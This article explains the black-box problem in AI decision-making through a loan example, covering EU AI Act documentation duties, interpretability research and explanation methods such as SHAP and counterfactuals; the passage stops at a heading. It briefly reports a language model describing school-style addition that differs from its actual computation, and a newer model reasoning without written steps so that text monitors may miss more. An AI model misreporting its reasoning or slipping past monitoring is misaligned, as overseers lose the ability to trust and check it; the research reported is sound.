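# The black-box problem in AI decision-making and how technical documentation is meant to reduce it

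## What the black-box effect means

The black-box effect occurs when people can see what goes into an artificial intelligence (AI) system and what comes out, but cannot follow how one led to the other. Researchers and lawmakers also call it opacity. It matters most when a system helps decide something about a person, such as whether to hire her or lend her money, because she may want to contest the decision and an authority may need to check that it was lawful. The European Union addresses the problem largely through record-keeping. Its 2024 AI Act requires the makers of certain systems to document how they built and tested them, and to keep those records ready for inspection.

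In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a loan, and her application lists her income, her debts, how long she has held her job and any payments she has missed. The lender's software calculates a 12 per cent chance that she will fail to repay. The lender rejects everyone above 10 per cent, so it rejects her. When she asks why, the loan officer can show her the application, the score and the limit, but he cannot say what in the application led to the score. Perhaps her debts weighed most, or perhaps they would not have mattered if she had been in her job longer. The score may also reflect something that should have played no part, such as a pattern in the data that stands in for her age or origin. The engineers at the company that made the software may not know either.

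The score may still be accurate. A model can predict repayment very well even if nobody can follow it, and being easy to follow does not make a rule accurate. The score is also normally consistent, so if the officer enters the same application tomorrow, the same software should return the same 12 per cent. The computer could print every step of its calculation, but a person reading the printout would find nothing she could recognise as a reason.

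### The model and the parties around it

Such software relies on a model, a mathematical formula that turns the entries in an application into a score. The formula may be enormous. Developers choose only its general form and leave many of its numbers, called parameters, to be set by training. During training, a computer runs the model on past loans, compares its scores with what the borrowers did, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the outcomes well. Once training ends, the parameters determine the score the model will give any application. The AI Act similarly defines training data as data for "fitting its learnable parameters", as quoted in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke that marks the latest changes.

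The developers choose the past loans, the form of the model and the target for training, but they do not choose the parameters. By contrast, a programmer who types in a rule such as "refuse if debts exceed half of yearly income" can later point to it. The lender's limit of 10 per cent is a rule of this kind. It belongs to the system, meaning the model together with the software and settings around it, and anyone can follow it. The opaque part of the refusal is how the model gets from the application to the figure of 12 per cent.

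The law assigns duties by role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. Older texts, including the 2021 draft of the Act, call it the user. Here the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built its own scoring system and used it under its own name would be both. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom a system helps to make a decision. The Act applies to affected persons in the Union but does not define the term. The authority is usually a market surveillance authority, a national body that can inspect systems on the market and act against those that break the rules.

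### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

The loan officer's silence could have several causes, which need different remedies. Jenna Burrell, who studied technology and society at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016).

One is secrecy, when a company or public body deliberately keeps its method to itself. Burrell allowed that there can be good reasons for this. Competitors would copy the method, and people who knew it could game it, as spammers would if they knew what a spam filter looks for. Secrecy can also hide discrimination or help a company avoid regulators. In the loan case, the software company may decline to tell the lender more than the score.

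Lack of technical skill also makes these systems opaque. Few people can read computer code, and fewer can read the code of a machine-learning system. Even if the software company gave the applicant everything it had, she would not understand the decision any better. The same may be true of the loan officer and, more worryingly, of the official whose job is to inspect the system.

The black-box effect is distinctive because such models work differently from the way people reason. Training is an optimisation, a search for the parameter values that give the smallest error on past cases. The search is high-dimensional, meaning that it handles a very large number of quantities at once, and it will settle on any combination of them that lowers the error, whether or not a person would recognise that combination as a reason.

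Burrell worked through two small examples of the mismatch. In one, a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) recognised handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell digits apart would talk about loops, bars and slanting lines, but the network did not divide up the task that way. The other was a spam filter. People recognise a scam by its genre, such as the stranger abroad who needs help moving a fortune. The filter treated an email as a bag of words in no particular order, gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A reader can inspect every weight, but the list does not resemble an explanation a person would give.

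Different people face different combinations of these causes. The applicant faces all of them. The lender may employ someone who can read code, but that person still faces the supplier's secrecy. The software company's engineers can read the code and have access to it, so they face only the mismatch.

Disclosure ends secrecy, at least for whoever receives the information. It need not be public, since an inspector under a duty of confidentiality can read what a competitor cannot. Lack of skill is harder to address. Raw code will not help someone who cannot read it, but a plain written account might, and an authority can hire people with the right training. Disclosure alone does very little about the mismatch. Suppose the software company published every parameter and every past loan in its training data. The reader would then know as much as the company's engineers, who could not explain the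 12 per cent either. She could learn from the company's test results how often the model errs, and about whom, which is useful, but not why this applicant got this score. Burrell therefore suggested other responses to the mismatch, such as using simpler models or keeping machine learning out of some critical uses altogether.

Keeping the causes of opacity apart is useful because a company that does not want to show its method can claim that nobody would understand it anyway, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether this is true or an excuse. If the scoring method turns out to be a ten-line table that assigns points for income and debts, the opacity came from secrecy, and showing people the table would remove it.

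### How the term entered EU policy

The European Commission, the EU's executive, brought the term into the preparation of the AI Act with its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document on ideas for a law. The *White Paper* listed opacity ("black box-effect") alongside complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour as traits of many AI technologies. Laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer rights already covered decisions that companies made with AI, so in theory the refused applicant had rights. But the Commission wrote that authorities and affected people might "lack the means to verify how a given decision" was made, and an authority cannot enforce a rule when it cannot tell whether anyone has broken it. People who had been harmed would have similar trouble in court. For instance, the victim of a self-driving car's error would have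 to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the damage.

Elsewhere in the same document the European Commission touched on a technical remedy. It described machine learning as having limited interpretability, and suggested that combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which people write the rules, might make results easier to explain. That was a hope for research. For the law it proposed record-keeping. The companies behind high-risk systems would keep:

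- records of the data on which they trained and tested the system, including how they selected those data;
- documentation of the programming and of the methods for training and testing;
- in some justified cases, the data sets themselves.

They would keep this material for a limited period and show it to authorities on request, with trade secrets protected where necessary. In Burrell's terms, the proposal would leave most of the secrecy in place for everyone except the authorities. Deployers would also receive information about what a system can and cannot do. The AI Act has since turned the list into technical documentation, the record of a system's purpose, design, data, tests and risks that a provider must keep ready for authorities.

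The European Commission wrote that, with such records, potentially problematic decisions could be "traced back and verified". It also wrote that companies that must keep records have a reason to think about the rules early in development. This more modest benefit is plausible whatever the state of the technology, but the claim about tracing and verifying decisions needs testing because the case for documentation as a remedy for the black-box effect depends on it.

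The usefulness of these records depends on what "traced back" means. An inspector might trace the refusal to choices that people made, such as the software company training its model on loans from a single region or never checking its errors among young applicants. Records of programming, data and methods suit that purpose well. The inspector might instead want to trace the refusal to whatever in the application caused it, which is what the applicant asked about. Every item on the list describes the system as it was before she applied, so none concerns her application. In a footnote, the European Commission gave two examples of useful documentation, which were what the model should optimise for and the weights that its designers give to certain parameters at the outset. The first would be of some use to an inspector, but the second would reveal less about a trained model, because training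 changes the weights and the applicant's score depends on their final values.

Besides documentation, the European Commission wanted results to be reproducible, authorities to be able to test systems where appropriate, and people to oversee them. One of its examples of oversight resembles the loan case: software may refuse a credit card application, provided that a human can review the refusal afterwards. However, if the reviewer has only the information the loan officer had, she can form her own opinion of the application but cannot tell whether the score was sound.

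### Which systems count as high-risk

In 2020 the European Commission proposed limiting these duties to AI that met two conditions. The system had to be used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the use itself had to be risky. Software for scheduling hospital appointments would meet the first condition but normally not the second. The duties would also apply to AI used for recruitment or remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, in any sector. The Commission's examples did not include lending.

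Under Article 6 of the final Act, a system is instead high-risk if it qualifies under either of two lists. The first, Annex III, covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include screening job applicants and, under essential services, judging whether a person is creditworthy. The second, Annex I, lists EU product laws, including those that cover medical devices, lifts and toys. A system qualifies under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must also pass a check by an outside body before it goes on sale.

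According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 58*, essential services are a concern because people need them to take full part in society or to improve their standard of living. A system with a use listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A provider who relies on this exception must document the reasoning and register the system. But the exception does not cover systems that profile people, as Osborne Clarke's edition of Article 6 confirms. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to assess things such as a person's economic situation or reliability. Scoring loan applicants is clearly profiling, so the lender's system is high-risk.

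### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed them mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The regulation also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Corresponding requirements are to be added to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

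According to a footnote in the regulation, the European Parliament adopted its position on this amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted its decision on 29 June. The Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, which therefore cannot be right. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

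The new dates may change nothing for systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before then may go on selling others of the same design without new obligations. Suppose the software company supplied its scoring system to a first lender in 2026 and leaves the design alone. It would then not have to give the authorities technical documentation for that system under the Act, even for a loan that a later customer refuses in 2029. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

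As of December 2026, the Act has not yet required any provider to produce technical documentation for a high-risk system. Evidence on whether this documentation helps therefore has to come from older laws with similar requirements.

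## How a trained model gives useful answers that nobody can trace

### What training does

Training starts from arbitrary parameters, so a model's first scores are worthless. To improve them, the computer takes a past loan and finds the difference between the model's score and the outcome, recorded as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A formula called the loss turns this difference into one number, for instance by squaring it. The computer then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats the process with another loan.

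To find that direction, the computer works out a gradient for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and the others stayed put. For a parameter w and a loss L, the update is:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. If raising w would raise the loss, the gradient is positive, so the update lowers w.

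Suppose a model has only two parameters, currently a starting risk of 0.10 and an extra 0.20 for anyone who has missed a payment. A borrower with a missed payment scores 0.30. She defaulted, so the gap is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 and the squared loss is 0.49. The gradient for each parameter is 2 × (−0.70) = −1.40. With a learning rate of 0.01, each parameter rises by 0.014, which raises her score to 0.328 and cuts the loss to about 0.45. If the next borrower missed a payment but repaid the loan, the same calculation lowers both parameters. After many passes over thousands of loans, the increases and decreases roughly cancel, and the parameters change little.

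No step in this training involves a reason for the model's answers. Developers can add goals besides a low loss, such as keeping the parameters small, but these are also quantities to minimise. The people who train a model may not understand the result. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 blog post by the AI company Anthropic, described the strategies that its models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

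### A model small enough to read

The lender's software would have far too many parameters to print. A toy version can stand in for it, with two yes-or-no facts about the applicant and a limit of 50 per cent instead of 10:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.30 × max(0, a + b − 1)

The value of a is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and the value of b is 1 if she has recently changed address. Each is otherwise 0, so only four applications are possible. The last term is the kind of unit that makes up many neural networks. It adds up its inputs, subtracts a threshold and passes on the result, or 0 if the result is negative.

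| Missed payment (a) | Recent move (b) | Calculation | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.20 | 0.30 | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.20 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 | 0.70 | refuse |

The unit contributes only when both facts are true. Without it, the applicant in the last row would score 0.40 and get her loan. The loan officer could therefore give her a full answer by explaining that neither the missed payment nor the move alone would have led to a refusal, but that the model adds a penalty when both are present.

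Even here, the answer depends on how the model happens to do the sum. A second formula gives exactly the same four scores:

risk = 0.10 + 0.50a + 0.10b − 0.30 × max(0, a − b)

This version adds 0.50 for a missed payment, subtracts 0.30 of that if the applicant has not moved, and adds nothing extra for a combination. The two formulas have the same loss on any set of past loans, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. The refused applicant's explanation for her 0.70 would depend on which formula the software company's training had reached.

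### From one readable unit to millions

The toy model is readable because its inputs have plain meanings, it has only one unit, and a person can work through every possible application. Thirty yes-or-no facts would allow more than a billion applications. In a larger network, most units also take their inputs from other units instead of the application form, so they may respond to patterns that a loan officer wouldn't recognise.

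Units may also have overlapping roles. Suppose two units have to represent three facts about an applicant. A missed payment raises the first unit's value, a recent move raises the second's, and a short time in the job raises both. If both values are high, the applicant may be new in her job, or she may have missed a payment and moved house. Someone who inspects only these two units cannot tell which, though other units may hold enough information to settle it.

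Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it has several seemingly unrelated roles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) named polysemantic units as one reason language models are hard to interpret. The usual explanation for these units, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it cannot give each concept its own unit. Large models have millions of such units or more, so a full list of their parameters would explain little.

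### A small network that learned to add

Researchers have nevertheless worked out some of the methods that models learn in training. In one early success, they found how a model does addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count returns to 0 after 112.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but still failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes over the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent. Training had evidently produced a general method that nobody had programmed.

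The method was trigonometry. For a given frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then computes its answer in four steps:

1. It converts the two numbers, a and b, into angles wa and wb, which it represents by their sines and cosines.
2. It combines the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This amounts to turning through the first angle and then through the second.
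3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for five frequencies and adds up the results. One wave alone would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, but the five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network worked this way. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the loss on unseen addition problems fell to about a fifth of its previous value. These results are strong evidence because they show that the account predicts the effects of changing the network.

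Few people would add two numbers by rotating around a circle, so the network is a clear case of the mismatch Burrell described between how models work and how people reason. It was also unusually easy to interpret because it was tiny, the researchers could check every possible input, and the task had an exact mathematical structure to look for, whereas no such structure connects a missed payment to a default.

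Later work on similar problems shows that a network's method can seem hard to read because of the tool used to study it. Networks can also learn multiplication on a clock, but earlier analyses had found a dense jumble of frequencies, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the jumble to the analysts' use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication revealed a simple pattern. The network converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with logarithm tables. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

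Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for clock addition. This is the problem of the two loan formulas in a real network. An explanation of how one trained model works may not hold for the next version, even if both give the right answers.

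### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic attempted something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They could not read its units directly, so they trained a replacement model to imitate part of it. The replacement has 30 million features, artificial units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

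When the prompt was 36 + 59, the graph split into two paths. One path used the numbers' rough sizes to reach a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, the method schools teach. The graph did not show this method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the difference arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through the adjustment of its parameters, which need not lead to the same method. If a lender asked a language model to score an application and justify the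 score, the justification might likewise be what a loan officer would typically write, regardless of how the model had produced the score.

The table feature was also active in text that didn't pose a sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

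Their medical examples come closer to decisions about people. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to name one other symptom to ask about. It named visual disturbances. The researchers found active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. In another example, the patient was a tired man with swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether this answer came from comparing diagnoses.

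The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The graphs also describe the replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly, so each graph is a hypothesis until an experiment on the original supports it. An authority that wanted to trace a particular refusal could not count on the method working for that case.

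### How far tracing had come by late 2026

In the 2025 work, people grouped and labelled the features in each graph by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model for this step and got useful labels, though only for one model and a limited set of tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, in a paper that compared part of Claude's processing to a theory of conscious thought. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, points out that many readers mistook this analogy for a claim that Claude is conscious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version of the lens more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary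 findings at a lab meeting.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, made a more radical suggestion. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the units had been readable all along and that researchers, himself included, had misread the standard evidence for superposition. The most famous polysemantic unit, in an old image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising a report in MIT Technology Review. He estimates that about 90 per cent of units in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, have one main job, counting each unit's positive and negative responses separately. He calls the whole argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as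 one job.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* in which AI agents wrote short descriptions of the units in a newer Qwen model. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that the unit responded to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is impressive for units that many had considered unreadable, although random text is an easy comparison. The researchers also found that some units really are polysemantic.

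Others were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. The two sides are partly measuring different things. A reader can learn from a good description when a unit responds, but still not know how millions of units together turned one application into one score.

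By December 2026, two of the leading research teams had moved away from the goal of understanding models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. Anthropic's team made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once aimed to break models down completely into readable parts, but now concentrates on uses such as monitoring models and finding out why a particular one misbehaved. This work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey reports, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more.

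As of December 2026, specialists can work out part of how a large model reached some of its outputs and sometimes confirm their findings by experiment. They cannot take an arbitrary output and trace it all the way back to the input.

### Measuring reliability without tracing

A company does not have to trace a model to find out how often it is wrong. Suppose the software company sets aside 1,000 past loans that played no part in training. It runs the model on them, compares the resulting decisions with what the borrowers did, and counts 80 errors. The error rate is 8 per cent. Another 1,000 loans would have given a slightly different count, so a statistician would add a margin of error:

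1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6.3 and 9.7 per cent. Calculating this range doesn't require knowing what happens inside the model, so the method works equally well for the toy formula, a network with a billion parameters, or a loan officer who decides by instinct.

But the test result holds only for cases like those in the test. If all 1,000 loans went to salaried employees when unemployment was low, the result is a poor guide to how the model will perform for self-employed applicants in a recession. Lenders also learn whether a borrower repays only if they lend to her, so past loans leave out the applicants they turned away, for whom a wrong refusal matters most.

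An average error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. If 100 of the 1,000 borrowers were under 25 and the model got 20 of them wrong, its error rate was 20 per cent for them and less than 7 per cent for everyone else. The company can discover this by counting the errors for young borrowers separately, if it thinks to do so and has enough of them in the sample. For 100 people, the margin of error grows to nearly 8 percentage points. The refused applicant cannot learn from even a precise error rate whether the model was wrong about her.

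### Good scores for bad reasons

A model can do well on a test by relying on a pattern that happens to coincide with the right answer in the available data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Two medical cases show different ways it can be discovered.

*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom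 to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and judged the network too risky to use.

More ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care and survived, so each prediction of low risk counted as correct. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it absurd.

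The second case was software for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. A network could therefore score well without detecting the disease, by recognising where an image came from using clues such as the lettering on the film or the patient's position. The systems looked accurate on images from the same collections but did much worse on images from other hospitals. That test was enough to reveal the weakness, and methods that highlight which parts of an image influenced the output helped to identify the cause.

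A credit model might learn that customers of a certain branch rarely default, when they actually pay on time because the branch manager calls them before each payment is due. The model's predictions would pass tests on past loans but fail once the manager retired.

### The argument from medicine

Some philosophers of medicine think that demands for explanation are misplaced when tests have shown that a system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that these drugs help patients is enough to justify using them. On this view, an accurate model should be judged the same way, and a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will misdiagnose some patients whom the more accurate one would have diagnosed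 correctly.

The second part of the argument is that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them, and died at a higher rate than the comparison group. A readable model could encourage the same mistake, because readers may mistake the correlations it shows for causes.

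Defenders of this view also interpret the asthma case differently. The model correctly predicted who would die under the care that hospitals were then giving, and the error would have been to use that prediction to decide who could safely go without that care. They propose approving each system for a specific task, testing it on that task against existing practice, and continuing to check it in use. This is sound advice, but someone has to suspect that the two questions differ before anyone can test for the difference, and in this case the suspicion came from reading a rule.

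Human decisions are opaque too. An experienced loan officer may turn down an application because something about it bothers him, and come up with an acceptable reason afterwards. Doctors often have to judge how a treatment will suit a patient unlike those in the trials, and nobody can fully reconstruct how they weigh the differences. In some ways software is easier to examine. An inspector can run 1,000 old applications through it overnight, or submit the same application twice with one entry changed. The second test would hardly work with a loan officer, because he would remember the first version.

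Still, a loan officer can answer follow-up questions, and his employer can discipline him for ignoring the rules. People also have a fair idea of how other people go wrong, which helps them find mistakes. Different officers make different mistakes, but if five lenders use the same model, all five will refuse an applicant whom it wrongly rejects.

Other replies come from within medicine. One is that doctors may distrust and ignore a system they cannot follow, so a slightly less accurate model that they do use could help more patients. Another comes from Bjerring and Busch. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, they accept that doctors may come to have a professional duty to follow AI systems that outperform them. But they object that a doctor who cannot understand a recommendation cannot discuss the grounds for it with the patient, who then has less information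 for deciding whether to consent.

The analogy with medicine is weaker still for loans. A patient and her doctor normally want the same result, so she has good reason to accept whatever works most often. A lender can profit from scores that are right on average, but a refused applicant cares about her own case and may have legal rights that do not depend on averages. If the model lowered her score because of a pattern that acts as a proxy for her ethnic origin, the refusal could be unlawful even if the pattern helps predict defaults, and the model's error rate could still be 8 per cent.

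## What explanation methods recover of a single decision

An error rate is an average, so it doesn't explain the refused applicant's own score. Post-hoc explanation methods aim to explain a model's output after it has been produced, using a separate procedure that usually doesn't look inside the model. The procedure changes entries in the application, runs the altered versions through the model and records how the score changes. A lender can therefore use it even on software whose parameters the supplier keeps secret.

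### Sharing out the score

Many of these methods give each fact in the application a share of the score. They usually calculate the shares with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the facts, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline application used for comparison. The method starts from the baseline, switches the facts to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score moves each time. Because a fact's effect can depend on which facts were switched before it, the method averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

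The general formula appears in Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. The share of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of facts that leaves out fact i, including the empty group. There are n facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the n facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

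The toy model from the previous section has only two facts, so each fraction is one half. Its refused applicant had missed a payment and recently moved, and scored 0.70. A baseline applicant who had done neither scored 0.10, which leaves a difference of 0.60 to divide between the two facts.

| Order | Missed payment adds | Recent move adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payment first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
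| Move first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Shapley values always add up to the gap, here 0.60. They depend only on the model's scores, so they are the same for the toy model's two formulas, which gave identical scores but suggested different explanations.

However, the shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the loan officer compares the applicant with someone who has also moved but has never missed a payment. That person scores 0.20, so the gap is 0.50. Both have moved, so the move gets a share of 0 and the missed payment gets the full 0.50. If the officer instead picks someone who missed a payment but has not moved, the move gets 0.40 and the missed payment gets 0. Depending on the baseline, he could truthfully blame the refusal mostly on the payment, entirely on the payment or entirely on the move. Each calculation is correct, but it answers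 a different question because it compares the applicant with a different person.

SHAP, the most widely used software for calculating Shapley values, usually averages over a reference set of many applications, which someone still has to choose. If half the applicants in it had neither problem and half had only moved, the shares would be 0.425 and 0.125. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral baseline, and using zero, the mean or the median can lead to very different explanations.

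The choice of comparison group can change the advice an applicant takes from an explanation. In a simulation of credit scoring, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) examines an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, the late payments were the main reason for the low standing. When the comparison was with successful applicants who had more similar payment records and used 27 per cent of their credit on average, the main reason was credit use. The first explanation would encourage the applicant to pay on time, and the second to pay off the cards. Official guidance on US lending rules describes comparisons with applicants who just passed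 and with all applicants as ways to select reasons, so US lenders have some freedom to choose the comparison.

An explanation also depends on how a company represents the data. Hwang and colleagues explained a model's prediction of one person's income from US census data. When age was given in years, it ranked as the most important input. When they grouped ages into 12 bands of equal width for the explanation, age fell to fifth place, although the model and its prediction had not changed. In other tests, merging White people with Black or Asian people into one category could bring the importance of race close to zero. A company worried about a discrimination claim could therefore choose a grouping that makes age or race look less important, and an outsider would see only routine data preparation.

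### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. In the toy model, if the applicant had not missed a payment, she would have scored 0.20 and received the loan. If she had not moved, she would have scored 0.30 and also received it. Both statements are true, neither requires a baseline, and she needs no mathematics to follow them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes counterfactuals as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions made about them.

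But each statement is incomplete without the other. If the loan officer mentions only the missed payment, the applicant won't learn that the model would have approved her loan despite it if she had stayed at her old address. With more facts, there are many more counterfactuals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 for each person in a well-known German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower. Researchers often look for the one closest to the real application, but someone has to decide whether another year in the job is a bigger change than a thousand euros less debt.

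Counterfactuals also depend on the model. Bordt and colleagues generated them for one model and tried them on a second that had made the same decision about the applicant. Fewer than half still worked. An applicant could therefore spend a year following a lender's advice and find that it no longer works because the lender has replaced its model.

A counterfactual explanation cannot by itself show an applicant that the refusal was wrong. Suppose she learns that the lender would have accepted her with one euro more in monthly income. That looks absurd, so she may reasonably conclude that the model has made a mistake. But the mistake could be accepting the hypothetical richer applicant rather than refusing her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves more generally that, even if a person's sense of what is reasonable is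 correct, a clash between it and a counterfactual shows only that the model errs somewhere near that person's case.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would give a lender reason to reverse the refusal by its own standards:

- A fact in her file is wrong, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The lender has ignored a further fact that would outweigh the others.
- Equally good models disagree about her.

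To find the third kind, the software company could train 100 models, varying only arbitrary settings such as the random starting values. If 70 refuse her and 30 accept her, at least 30 are wrong about what her application warrants, whichever answer is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. The company could calculate this figure for every applicant near the limit, and it might be more useful to her than a list of shares. Freiesleben and colleagues also suggest letting people run a limited number of altered applications through the model to check whether an error in their data mattered.

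### Methods that disagree

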